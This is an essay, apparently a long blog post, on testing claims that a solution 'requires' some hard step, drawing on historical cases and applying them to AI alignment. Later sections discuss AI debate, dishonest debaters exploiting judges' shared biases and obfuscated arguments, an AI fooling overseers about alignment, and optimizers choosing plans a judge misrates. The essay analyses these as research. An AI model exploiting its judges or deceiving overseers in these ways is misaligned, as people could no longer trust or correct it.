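Besides the trap and the drugged food, the commenters found more ways to bell the cat. One suggests persuading the cat's owners to put the bell on, perhaps with propaganda. Another wrote a sequel in which the young mouse finishes a pretty collar with no idea how to attach it, and a woman looking for soap finds it, thinks it's cute, and puts it on the cat. A third celebrates the belling of the cat while mourning ten of the "eleven Brave Companions". The idea seems to be that if each mouse can carry on where the last one stopped, ten mice who each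 get half a second before dying add up to the five seconds needed. Someone replied to congratulate this commenter on getting the key insight into one sentence.

The old mouse's rule that no mouse survives more than half a second beside the cat still holds in the cases of the trap, the owners and the eleven companions, but the requirement is gone. He had evidence against K, since no mouse could do the job in the obvious way, but that evidence did little to support N.

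(The sequel doesn't make the young mouse a good planner. He was lucky that somebody else could do the step he had ignored, and he would have been just as pleased with his collar if nobody could.)

### When no single step does the work

Yudkowsky warns that people can misuse the question "which step?" by insisting on too simple an answer. His example is the Scopes trial of 1925, in which Tennessee prosecuted a teacher for teaching evolution. He imagines the prosecution demanding to know which monkey gave birth to a non-monkey. There was no such monkey, because the change came in many small steps. This explanation would sound like Mr. L and his compensators to a prosecutor who had already decided what a good answer looks like.

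Mr. L's steps contribute nothing, however many there are, but the monkeys' steps each contribute a little, and a million small changes can turn a monkey-like ancestor into a person. So anyone who demands a decisive step first needs a reason to think that ordinary steps contribute nothing.

One commenter's rule is that you may ask which step defeats the difficulty if you can name an invariant, something that every ordinary step leaves unchanged. Suppose Alice has a fourteen-step proof of Löb's theorem, a result in logic, and Bob asks which step deals with the essential difficulty. She answers that every step is elementary and that together they prove the theorem. Bob has no valid objection, because he hasn't named an invariant that the steps would have to violate.

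But suppose Alice claims to have proved that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose answers are quick to check are not quick to solve. A proof "relativizes" if it would still work when every computer had free access to the same answer-giving black box. Computer scientists have shown that no such proof can settle the question, so if Alice is right, at least one of her steps must depend on there being no black box, and Bob can ask her which one.

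Another commenter asks what stops people from choosing an invariant that just restates the problem, such as "there is no bell on the cat". Nothing does, which is why the first point of the test matters. Every plan that works violates that invariant at the moment it succeeds, so you can't use the invariant to predict which plans will work. "No mouse lasts more than half a second" is more useful, because you can check a plan against it before trying the plan.

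It is hard to find anything comparable for AI. One commenter asks which conservation laws would force every alignment proposal to solve some "hard part". The closest they know of is an argument about systems that pursue outcomes, which they find intuitively compelling but much vaguer than any law of thermodynamics. They add that engineers often solve problems well enough by avoiding the hard part, but grant that having only one critical try is a reason to want a sounder solution. So someone with a many-part plan for safe AI can reasonably refuse to name one decisive step, unless the critic can explain why the parts together achieve nothing.

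Yudkowsky has another reason for wanting a short explanation, which doesn't depend on an invariant. Suppose an inventor tries a hundred variations on a design that doesn't work, misjudges each by a random amount, and keeps the one that looks best. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that one will look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is. Complicated designs are harder to judge, so the errors are larger. If the inventor can briefly explain how the design gets past the difficulty, other people can check that explanation without repeating the whole evaluation. Yudkowsky admits in a footnote that someone could also use this argument as an excuse to reject anything complicated.

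### What judges would need for debate to work

Yudkowsky put a question of this kind to Geoffrey Irving in August 2026, in a public debate at the ILIAD conference. Irving used to be chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and is now at Resolution, a new organisation that works on aligning superintelligence. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), a written record of the event, Yudkowsky began by saying he thought aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

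Irving and two colleagues had proposed a method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human decides who won. The hope is that lies are easier to refute than the truth, so that training the systems to win will train them to be honest, even about things the judge couldn't have worked out alone. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*, he compares judging a debate to watching gymnastics, since he is bad at gymnastics but can recognise a graceful flip.

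Yudkowsky wanted to know what happens if the judges make the same mistakes. According to his essay, he pointed out that debate wouldn't work if the judges were coin flips, and asked what property they need that coin flips lack, other than being statistically unbiased. Irving said it was a good question and that he might have to get back to him. A commenter also remembers Irving having no clear answer.

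Groups are good at removing errors that point in different directions, but they can't remove an error that most of their members share. Suppose 101 judges vote on one step of an argument, and each has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if the step is misleading, so that each judge has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and adding judges will lower that further.

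The judgements have to be correlated with the truth, which several commenters think is obviously the missing property. Coin flips are unbiased, but they are useless because they carry no information. Correlation can't be enough, though, because the debaters choose the steps. If most judges are right on 95% of the possible steps, a dishonest debater who has learned to win will look for the other 5%.

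A better reply in the comments is that Irving may have been wrong to accept the premise. The honest debater can choose steps too, and the idea behind debate is that some reply in the possible conversation lets the judge see the truth. Judges would then need to be right only in places where the honest debater can lead them. This requirement is weaker than being right about every step, but a judge who flips coins still wouldn't meet it.

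Irving's own work, however, shows how the honest debater might fail. He told 80,000 Hours about experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated the answers to physics problems before a judge who hadn't seen the problem's context. One winning strategy was to give a long, plausible argument with many parts and a mistake somewhere that neither debater could find. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the liar could reply that anyone who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it. Researchers call these obfuscated arguments. Irving says there is no good solution to them yet, and that nobody can currently prove, even in a toy setting, that such methods of oversight would work for a superintelligence.

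*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in its experiments. But Irving has written that the experiments since the original paper lacked the statistical power to detect the problem. If he is right, their failure to find it is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

The worry about judges was also there from the start. *AI safety via debate* asks whether anyone could talk a judge out of a falsehood the judge believed when the debate began. It also argues that debate would work well above some level of judging ability, though this leaves open whether people reach that level. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, co-authored by Irving, Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues (2025) list "good human input" among the things debate needs to solve the problem of rewarding the right behaviour. Irving and Yudkowsky therefore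 agree that debate requires something of its judges, and they disagree partly about whether real people can supply it.

Recent experiments give some idea. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates between AI systems about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches in a manipulative style, for instance with more jargon or more padding. On average this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. (The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so an average attempt might do less.)

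A shift of this size matters most when opinion is closely divided. If 55% of people would have accused the culprit, a majority of 101 independent judges would be right about 84% of the time. If that share fell by 8.6 points, to 46.4%, the majority would be right about 23% of the time. If the share started at 80%, the majority would almost always be right even after the same drop.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is more encouraging. Its title states the finding, and its design rules out the explanation that the judges already knew the answers. The two results are compatible, because debate can improve people's judgement on average and still leave them vulnerable to a debater who has learned what they fall for.

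A group can also sometimes reach the right answer when most of its members share an error. A commenter mentions the "surprisingly popular" method, which asks people for their own answer and how they expect others to answer, then picks the answer that does better than expected. Most people may think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The few who know it's Harrisburg also expect to be outnumbered, so "Harrisburg" gets more votes than the group predicted and wins. But this works only if some people know the answer, and on a hard question about superintelligence perhaps nobody would.

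Another commenter doubts that debate will work, but thinks every plan needs good judges, so that need doesn't count against debate in particular. If humans did all the alignment research themselves, they would also disagree, and somebody would have to decide who was right. The commenter suggests imagining a judge with unusual patience and discernment. Yudkowsky answers that the AI companies won't pick anyone good enough, and that an AI system able to solve alignment could fool even him about whether it had. Someone replies that it isn't settled whether AI would become able to solve alignment or to fool him first.

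Yudkowsky began with a requirement for debate, which other methods might avoid. During the exchange, this became a claim that every plan needs people who can tell good alignment work from bad. That claim covers many more solutions, so its support has to cover them too. A commenter who rejects the comparison with momentum says that getting good decisions from imperfect judges is more like building a bridge "out of things that aren't bridges". Enough planks joined together might cross a river that no single plank could, and independent judges can combine in a similar way. Judges who share an error are closer to Mr. L's wheels, at least until somebody finds a question on which they don't share it.

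In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving says he hopes Resolution will be able to show which training methods fail because of a known obstacle, such as obfuscated arguments, and which don't. He doesn't infer from debate's lack of a proof that it doesn't need one. He answers "Now" when asked when would be the right time to slow AI down.

### Every route, or every route so far

The opposite mistake is to list the routes you can think of, find a problem with each, and conclude that no route exists. Gwern's essay *Technology Forecasting* explains why this is tempting. A particular design often needs all its parts to work, so a critic can rule it out by finding one that won't. But a goal usually needs only one working route, and critics often conclude from one design's failure that nobody will reach the goal.

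Suppose a design needs four parts, each with an independent 80% chance of working. The design works with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Now suppose a goal has four independent routes, each with only a 20% chance of succeeding. They all fail with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 59%, which is higher than the design's chance even though each route alone will probably fail.

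Gwern applies this to cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that later technology will revive them. A critic might assign a 10% chance to each of four conditions: the person dies in a hospital, the body is preserved within hours, the company survives, and somebody can regrow a healthy body. Multiplied together, these give one chance in ten thousand. But a person can die somewhere else, another organisation might take over the bodies if the company goes bankrupt, and revival might not need a regrown body at all. The critic's figure covers only one way cryonics could work, so it isn't the overall chance of success.

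Gwern also describes a good objection. If all the important information in the brain disappears within minutes or hours of death, no route to cryonics will work, because they all need that information. A claim that something is required should aim for this kind of support. The example also shows why counting routes can mislead. If ten plans all need a mouse to survive beside the cat, they will all fail for the same reason, and the calculation that gave 59% doesn't apply to them.

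A list can settle whether a requirement is real if there is reason to think the list is complete. A mathematician may prove that there are only a few hundred possible cases and then check them all. Somebody who has organised many weddings can probably list what a wedding needs. Nobody has that experience with superintelligence, so a person who rejects monitoring, containment and a treaty, and concludes that only alignment is left, has shown at most that those three alternatives fail.

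People who dismiss the danger can make the same mistake. They may consider nuclear war, an engineered plague and chemical weapons, decide that an AI system couldn't kill everyone with any of them, and conclude that it couldn't kill everyone. Coral would call this ordinary paranoia. The mistake is worse if the system is trying to kill everyone, because it will look for methods they didn't consider.

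So Gwern's distinction helps both sides. People need only one way to make superintelligence safe, so a pessimist who has ruled out several hasn't shown that none would work. But disaster could also come by any one route, so a proposed cage has to hold against every method of escape the system could find, including ones its designers never considered. One successful test against the attacks they had thought of doesn't show that the cage is a bypass.

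One way to check a list is to give it to people who didn't help write it. Yudkowsky's essay included one promising approach for the mice, the sleeping cat, and readers soon added several more, so his list was incomplete. N deserves less confidence if capable newcomers keep finding routes past the stated difficulty, and slightly more if they suggest only new kinds of bell and paint.

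## Requirements that were bypassed and requirements that held

Readers of Yudkowsky's fable only had to imagine ways of getting a bell onto the cat. Inventors have sometimes found a way to do without something that experts had called necessary, and have made it work. A requirement that nobody could meet has stopped being an obstacle in at least five ways:

- Somebody dropped an assumption. X was necessary for one kind of solution, and another kind worked.
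- Something else did X's job.
- People accepted a weaker goal that didn't need X and served them nearly as well.
- A machine learned X from data, so nobody had to write X down.
- Somebody obtained X. The requirement was real, and people met it.

Most real cases are a mixture.

### A new metal or a new force

Simon Newcomb, one of the best-known American astronomers of his day, wrote in *Is the Airship Coming?* (September 1901) that a machine able to carry even one man from place to place at will "requires the discovery of some new metal or some new force".

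His main reason was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice the weight. Newcomb reckoned that the engine's power would also increase less than eightfold. He concluded that the smallest machines would fly first, and he expected a watchmaker to build the first successful one, which would carry nothing heavier than an insect. Birds seemed to support this, since the condor weighs much less than a man and was said to have trouble flying after a heavy meal.

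The arithmetic is correct, but it only shows that large machines are harder to fly than small ones of the same design. The doubled machine can make up for its relatively small wings by flying faster. Lift increases with the square of speed, so the machine must fly about 1.4 times as fast, and carrying eight times the weight at that speed takes roughly 11 times the power. Newcomb's enlarged engine gives less than eight times. A given design therefore has a size above which it can't fly, but whether a machine carrying a man exceeds that size depends on how much power the engine produces per kilogram. Unlike the old mouse, who knew that he needed five seconds and had half a second, Newcomb had no figure for this and knew only that flight gets harder as machines get bigger.

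He was also thinking of steam engines, and lighter engines already existed. Alberto Santos-Dumont won a prize in Paris in 1901 with a balloon driven by a petrol motor, according to the website Today in Science History.

The new metal Newcomb wanted had to form a sheet 20 metres square and a millimetre thick that was as stiff as a board and weighed no more than a ton. Aluminium nearly meets the weight limit, at about 1.1 tons, but a sheet that thin would bend easily. The Wright brothers were able to make stiff wings out of cloth, wood and wire because a braced frame can be stiff even if its parts aren't. They flew in December 1903. When the pilot Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* asked what Newcomb, who had died by then, would have said about a machine that used no new force or material.

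Newcomb raised a second difficulty in an article published on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights' first flight. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints a passage from it. An aeroplane stays up because it is moving, so Newcomb asked how the pilot could stop, and he doubted that any inventor had even put a workable answer on paper. The pilot can land while the aeroplane is still moving and stop on the ground. Glider pilots had been doing this for more than ten years, so Newcomb could have learned the answer from one of them.

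Nobody in 1901 could have been sure that people would soon fly. But a careful reader could have noticed that the requirement depended on a missing number and assumed steam engines and sheet-metal wings.

### A key that nobody carries

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages needed a shared key, and somebody had to deliver it beforehand without anyone else seeing it. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, mention couriers and registered mail as ways to do this. They also point out that a network of n people contains (n² − n)/2 pairs who might want to talk privately. If each pair needs its own key, a thousand people need 499,500 keys.

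In the 1960s, logic alone seemed to require that people sending secret messages share a secret with the recipient. James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that it was obvious to everyone, including him, that the recipient had to be in a different position from an eavesdropper. Otherwise, the eavesdropper could read whatever the recipient could. So nobody had any reason to look for a way to do without a shared secret.

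Then Ellis came across an October 1944 report from the Bell Telephone company. It proposed that the person receiving a call add loud noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear the noise, but the recipient, who had made it, could subtract it. The scheme was impractical and nobody used it, but it was still a counterexample because the caller and the recipient shared no secret. An eavesdropper with an identical telephone connected at the same point would still hear only noise.

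Ellis realised that everyone had assumed the recipient was passive. In a secret report of January 1970, *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, he wrote that the need for shared secret information was "generally regarded as self-evident", then showed that such information wasn't theoretically necessary. His proof used lookup tables far too large to build. He and his colleagues didn't know whether a practical version existed, and he later recalled worrying that some subtle law of mathematics might prevent one. Two colleagues found workable methods, Clifford Cocks in 1973 and Malcolm Williamson soon afterwards.

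None of this was public when Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had the same idea in 1974. In a proposal for a course project, he wrote that the requirement might seem "intuitively obvious" but that he believed it was false. His teacher rejected the proposal. Merkle says in *Public-Key Cryptography* that he dropped the course and kept working on the idea.

In his method, one person sends a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and hides a different key. The other person picks one at random, solves it, and announces its label, so that both now have the same key. An eavesdropper doesn't know which key the label belongs to and would have to solve half a million puzzles on average to find out, which takes 500 billion steps.

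When Merkle submitted this to a journal, the editor turned it down on an expert's advice. In her letter, Graham (1975) asked why he thought this much work would deter an enemy who could set many code-breakers to work at once. Her objection was fair, because the margin isn't very large. She also asked whether anyone else had investigated the approach and, if they had rejected it, why. GCHQ had investigated and accepted it, but didn't say so officially until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

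Diffie and Hellman published a method with a much wider margin in 1976, which Williamson had also found. Suppose Ann and Ben publicly agree on the numbers 3 and 17. Ann secretly picks 6, divides 3 to the power of 6 (729) by 17, and sends Ben the remainder, 15. Ben secretly picks 7, does the same with 3 to the power of 7, and sends Ann the remainder, 11. Ann then raises 11 to the power of 6, divides by 17, and gets a remainder of 8. Ben does the same with 15 to the power of 7 and also gets 8, so they now share the key 8 without either of them having sent it.

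An eavesdropper has heard 3, 17, 15 and 11, and needs to find which power of 3 leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 17. Anyone can do this by trying each power in turn when the numbers are this small, but nobody has published a way to do it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer when they are hundreds of digits long.

Ann and Ben still end up with a shared key, so the arithmetic has replaced only the courier. Their secrecy is also weaker. Diffie and Hellman distinguish systems that no amount of computing could break from systems that would take too much computing to break, and theirs is the second kind. Ellis had already noted in 1970 that an eavesdropper could always succeed by trying every possibility. So the old requirement still holds for secrecy against an enemy with unlimited computing power, but most people don't need that much secrecy.

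Ellis's broader principle also survived. The recipient does have to be in a different position from the eavesdropper, and Ben is, because he knows his 7. People had gone wrong in assuming that he must also share this knowledge with Ann before she could send him anything. (Ann still needs some assurance that the person at the other end is Ben. An enemy who can intercept her messages and answer in Ben's name can agree a key with her just as easily.)

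People could have doubted the requirement earlier, because the counterexample had been in a report for 25 years and nobody had ever proved the requirement. Diffie and Hellman were careful to call a shared key only "currently necessary". The failure to find another way did little to raise P(N), since by Ellis's account people had thought the task too obviously impossible to attempt.

### When the requirement is a theorem

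People have bypassed even requirements backed by a proof, which is the best support a requirement claim can have. Suppose several computers must all record a payment or all discard it, so that their accounts match. The computers send each other messages, and one of them may crash without warning.

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no procedure can guarantee that a group of computers will reach a decision if one of them may crash. The proof assumes that the procedure makes no random choices and that messages always arrive eventually but can take any length of time. It also assumes that the computers may run at any speed and have no synchronised clocks. They therefore can't tell a computer that has crashed from one that is very slow, and a single crash at the wrong moment can leave the rest waiting forever.

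The first part of the proof starts from two assumptions: that some procedure always reaches a decision despite one crash, and that the computers' starting votes, each 0 or 1, always fix that decision. Some set of votes leads to 0 and another leads to 1. Changing the first set into the second, one computer's vote at a time, must at some point switch the decision from 0 to 1. But the computer whose vote made the switch might have crashed before it sent anything. The others then couldn't tell which way it had voted, so they would have to reach the same decision in both cases, which is a contradiction.

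So for at least one set of starting votes, the outcome depends on the order in which messages arrive. The rest of the proof shows that an unlucky order can keep both outcomes possible forever, even though every message eventually arrives.

Fischer and colleagues' impossibility result is about getting computers that can fail to agree reliably when there is no limit on how long messages take. They say in their conclusion that it doesn't mean such problems can't be solved in practice. They suggest more realistic assumptions about timing, or a slightly weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1.

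People were already doing both. Fischer and colleagues first issued the theorem as a Yale research report in September 1982. In 1983, Ben-Or's *Another Advantage of Free Choice* described a procedure that uses random choices to reach a decision with probability 1, as long as a majority of the computers keep running. It makes no assumptions about timing and works even if an opponent who knows everything about the system controls the delays.

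A simplified example shows why randomness helps. If five deadlocked computers each toss a coin every round and finish when all five coins match, they have a 1 in 16 chance of finishing in each round. The chance that they are still deadlocked after 100 rounds is (15/16)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.16%, and it keeps shrinking with more rounds. The theorem implies that an endless deadlock must remain possible, but its probability is zero.

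Another way around the theorem is to change the assumption about timing. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), considered networks where delays have a limit that nobody knows in advance. The work won a prize, and DISC's citation, *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), credits it with giving engineers the right tool for building systems that tolerate faults. Such a system never records two contradictory decisions. It may have to wait while the network is unstable, but it makes progress once the network is stable again. A survey, *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus*, adds two more ways around the theorem, which are to give the computers a means of detecting failures or a stronger way to coordinate than plain messages.

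None of these bypasses contradicts the theorem, because each one gives up something that Fischer and colleagues had assumed or demanded. That made them unusually easy to foresee, since anyone who read the conditions carefully had a list of places to look. Fischer and colleagues pointed to two of those places themselves. Nobody could have made a similar list from Newcomb's demand for a new metal, because he hadn't said exactly how it followed from his assumptions.

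### An encyclopedia that nobody wrote

The philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the first person to work on machine translation more than half-time, but by 1960 he was one of its harshest critics. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) asks how a computer could translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a child looking for his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Grammar doesn't settle which is meant, and neither would a rule based on nearby words. Such a rule might correctly choose the writing instrument in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it would wrongly make the same choice in "The inkstand was in the pen".

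Readers get it right because they know how big toy boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why somebody couldn't give the machine this knowledge. He replied that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and he called the idea of such an encyclopedia "utterly chimerical". People know too many facts to list. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine do the same.

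He also warned against measuring progress by how much ambiguity a program removed. A sentence of twenty Russian words might have tens of thousands of possible renderings. If a program cut these to about eighty, its makers would think they had nearly finished, but choosing among those eighty could take many times the effort already spent. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that fully automatic translation would "never approach" the quality of a qualified human translator. Oettinger (1963), another researcher in the field, broadly agreed with his criticism.

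Today's language models usually translate the sentence correctly, though nobody wrote down for them that toy boxes are bigger than fountain pens. Their makers trained them to predict enormous amounts of text, and in the process they learned enough about boxes and pens to choose the right word.

Whether this counts as a bypass depends on what X was. If Bar-Hillel's requirement was that somebody must write an encyclopedia for the machine, it turned out to be unnecessary. If it was that the machine must somehow have information about the ordinary sizes of things, the requirement held and learning from text met it. (Some people hope that AI systems will pick up human values in the same way, which is a separate question.)

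Bar-Hillel's demonstration is an appendix to his survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, and a remark in the survey itself has held up better. He says that machines that can't learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", will never consistently produce good translations. So he had named the right kind of solution in 1960. But he had little hope for the nearest thing to it at the time, which was gathering statistics about language, and he criticised colleagues for spending so much effort on it.

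He was wrong that no imaginable program could do it, but he was right about the "foreseeable future", which mattered more to people deciding how to spend money in 1960. He advised them to lower the goal and build systems in which a machine did part of the work and a human editor finished it. Someone else might have reasoned that good translation can't require general knowledge, since nobody can give a machine general knowledge, so an easier method must be close. That person would have waited decades, and a bypass that arrives after the deadline doesn't make N false.

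Bar-Hillel also thought some researchers were lowering the goal in the wrong way, by aiming for output that read smoothly and was right about 95% of the time. He preferred output that was visibly rough wherever the machine was unsure, because a reader might not notice a mistake in smooth prose and might act on it. His warning still applies to modern systems, which can make mistakes in fluent sentences.

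### Requirements that people met

Sometimes there is no way to do without X, and people get X because they try hard enough. A nuclear bomb needs a material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and uranium straight from the ground can't. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs during the Second World War, had to produce a material that could. *Technology Forecasting* describes several possible methods of refining uranium or plutonium, each of which faced formidable obstacles. Critics predicted failure. Because money was not a constraint, the project pursued several methods at once.

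So N was true, and K turned out to be true as well. It would have been wrong to conclude from the difficulty of getting the material that a bomb didn't need it, or that nobody would build one. When people say that nobody can do X, they often mean that nobody can do it with the money and staff usually available, and that may stop being true when a government decides to pay.

Claims about what a solution must achieve have lasted better than claims about how it must be achieved. The requirement for a bomb held only if it was stated broadly enough to allow plutonium as well as refined uranium. Aircraft needed stiff wings and enough engine power for their weight, but they didn't need a new metal. The recipient of a secret message needs some advantage over an eavesdropper, but no courier has to bring it.

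But a claim can be so broad that it is true by definition, like "a flying machine needs whatever will keep it up". "A flying machine needs an engine that produces a certain amount of power per kilogram" is more useful, because someone can measure whether an engine meets that requirement.

### Why the remembered cases mislead

These cases are not a random sample, so we cannot use the proportion that ended in a bypass to estimate how often requirements are bypassed in general.

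Suppose experts have called 100 things necessary, and people later bypassed 20 of them. A bypass makes a good story, so suppose books include 90% of those cases. When a requirement holds, nothing much happens, so suppose books include only 10% of those cases. Readers will then find 18 requirements that were bypassed and 8 that held. If they judge by these cases, they will think that about 69% of requirements are bypassed, when the true figure is 20%.

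Newcomb gives an example of a requirement that held, which is the kind people forget. Rain needs moist air in the right condition to condense, and nobody knew how to bring such air to a dry place. Some people thought loud explosions might work instead, and Congress paid for a party to set off dynamite in the sky over Texas. Newcomb thought they might as well have used dynamite to raise the tide in New York Harbor whenever a large ship needed to leave. People ridiculed the scientists who called the experiment absurd. Nobody makes rain with dynamite today, but those scientists didn't become famous for being right.

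Newcomb had also considered the selection effect. He rejected the argument "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", at least for wonders that people had long wanted but never achieved. He thought the wisest person alive in 1801, if asked to describe the coming century, would probably have predicted flying machines but not the railway or the telegraph. On this view, the great inventions mostly weren't solutions to old, famous problems. He gave squaring the circle as an example of a famous problem that was never solved, and suggested that flight might be another.

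Newcomb was wrong about flight, but he was right that a list of past successes doesn't show that the next requirement will be bypassed. Pointing this out doesn't show that the requirement will hold, though. His only argument for that was about scaling, and it didn't include a number.

The record is also biased in the other direction. Some requirements seem to have held only because nobody tested them, as with shared keys before Ellis, and people don't always publish the bypasses they find. A historian writing in 1975, with GCHQ's work still secret and Merkle's paper rejected, would have listed the shared key among the requirements that had held. So we don't know the true proportion of requirements that hold, and it probably differs a great deal between fields. It is better to look at the support for a particular requirement than to start from a general belief about how often experts are wrong.

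People in the successful cases could also fail many times and carry on. Santos-Dumont built five airships before the one that won the prize. According to *Technology Forecasting*, Edison tried hundreds of light bulb variants before he found a filament that worked. In cryptography, Ellis describes various early ideas at GCHQ that turned out to have flaws. Merkle and Hellman later published a scheme based on a different mathematical problem. Ellis reports that the scheme is weak, but cryptographers had other methods to use.

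Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of success, independently of the others. After 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Now suppose each failure has a one in ten chance of ending the effort for good. Each attempt then has a 5% chance of success and a 9.5% chance of ending the effort in failure, and otherwise people try again. Even with no limit on the number of attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%. If every failure is final, the chance is 5%.

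Newcomb made a similar point about ships. A steamer whose engine breaks down floats until somebody repairs it or help arrives. If steamers sank with everyone on board whenever their engines failed, he wrote, there would be no steam navigation. He expected engine failure to count against aeroplanes, and early aeroplanes did kill many of the people who flew them. But each crash killed only a few, and the survivors could examine the wreckage and build a better machine.

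## Must we specify human values or understand the network's internals?

Bar-Hillel thought that a translating machine would need an encyclopedia that nobody could write. People who worried about superintelligence once thought something similar about human values. They expected a very capable system to pursue whatever goal its makers gave it. Somebody therefore had to specify the goal, but people care about far too many things to list.

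Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a wish. Your mother is inside a burning building, and you wish for her to be further from its centre. Throwing her out would grant the wish. You could add that she has to survive, but she might survive with terrible burns, and each correction leaves out something else you care about. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) discusses another of his examples, in which somebody specifies human values but forgets about boredom. The resulting future might be one perfect moment repeated again and again.

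Nobody ever wrote such a list, yet today's language models give sensible advice about burning buildings. Someone who made the unmet-requirement argument in 2010 would have been right that a written list was unnecessary, but not for the reason they gave.

### What the early authors said was hard

In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, argued that language models should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful. They replied that he had misunderstood what they found hard. The disagreement is easier to follow if we separate three jobs: writing values down, having a judge (something people can consult to find out whether an outcome is good), and getting a powerful system to act on the judge's verdicts.

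By 2017 at the latest, MIRI was proposing that AI systems learn human values from data, rather than asking people to write them down. Its technical agenda from that year, quoted in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), calls writing out people's full intentions "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks". It compares the problem to recognising cats in pictures, which nobody can program a rule to do but a system can learn from examples. People who say that learning from data refuted MIRI are therefore citing a method that MIRI had recommended.

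The same agenda warned that a system could learn what its makers intended without being motivated to act on it. For example, people know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, yet they use contraceptives. The warning supports MIRI's claim that it always regarded getting a system to act on values as a separate problem from getting it to learn them.

Barnett's argument is about finding a judge of outcomes that people can use, which he calls the value identification problem. He distinguishes this from getting an AI system to understand values. A system might understand them perfectly but lie about them or stay silent, and then nobody could use it as a judge. Barnett argues that GPT-4, the leading language model when he wrote, would tell people which outcomes were good about as reliably as an ordinary person.

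MIRI's researchers did say that this would be hard. In 2016 Nate Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". According to a 2017 article on the website Arbital, every formal proposal for a function that would work out human values had failed immediately. In a talk that year, Soares discussed the Mickey Mouse film in which a magic broom, told to fill a cauldron, floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI, and said that most of the critical work lay in designing a good way to learn values and making sure that the system pursued the result.

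Soares named both jobs, so Barnett seems to be right about the history. Barnett never says that MIRI expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values, though some replies treat him as if he had.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barnett's essay that he has never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He says the complexity of what people want matters because somebody has to get all of it into the system's preferences, which is harder than getting in something simple. He compares better prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well use them, but friction in the bearings was never the main reason it wouldn't work.

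Yudkowsky is talking about what a superintelligence would know, while Barnett is talking about what people can use before one exists. A colleague of Yudkowsky's, whom Barnett quotes, granted that neither of them had expected AI to handle language so well so early. Language models are therefore good news, at least about timing, because people would have had little time to use that ability if it had arrived only just before superintelligence.

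### Whether a judge is enough

Barnett's critics and supporters agreed on a short version of his proposal, which is that the instruction "ask a language model what is good" takes very little code, so human values no longer look like a tiny target that is hard to describe. One commenter objected that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" also takes very little code, and nobody thinks it makes alignment easier.

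Others found this comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone would be slow and wouldn't know the background to each decision, whereas a language model could be part of the system and follow its reasoning. That would make the advice better, but neither the phone call nor the built-in model includes a step that gets a powerful system to take the advice. Barnett acknowledges this, since he claims only to have a judge.

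Barnett thinks the judge only needs to be as good as an ordinary person, because Yudkowsky's essay on wishes was about the judgements "you would make". This seems a reasonable reading. But a judge that is good enough for conversation might fail when a system searches for plans that score highly. Suppose the judge is right about 99.9% of plans, and a system considers a million. The judge will be wrong about a thousand, and if some of those get the highest marks, the system will pick one of them. A dishonest debater exploits human judges in the same way.

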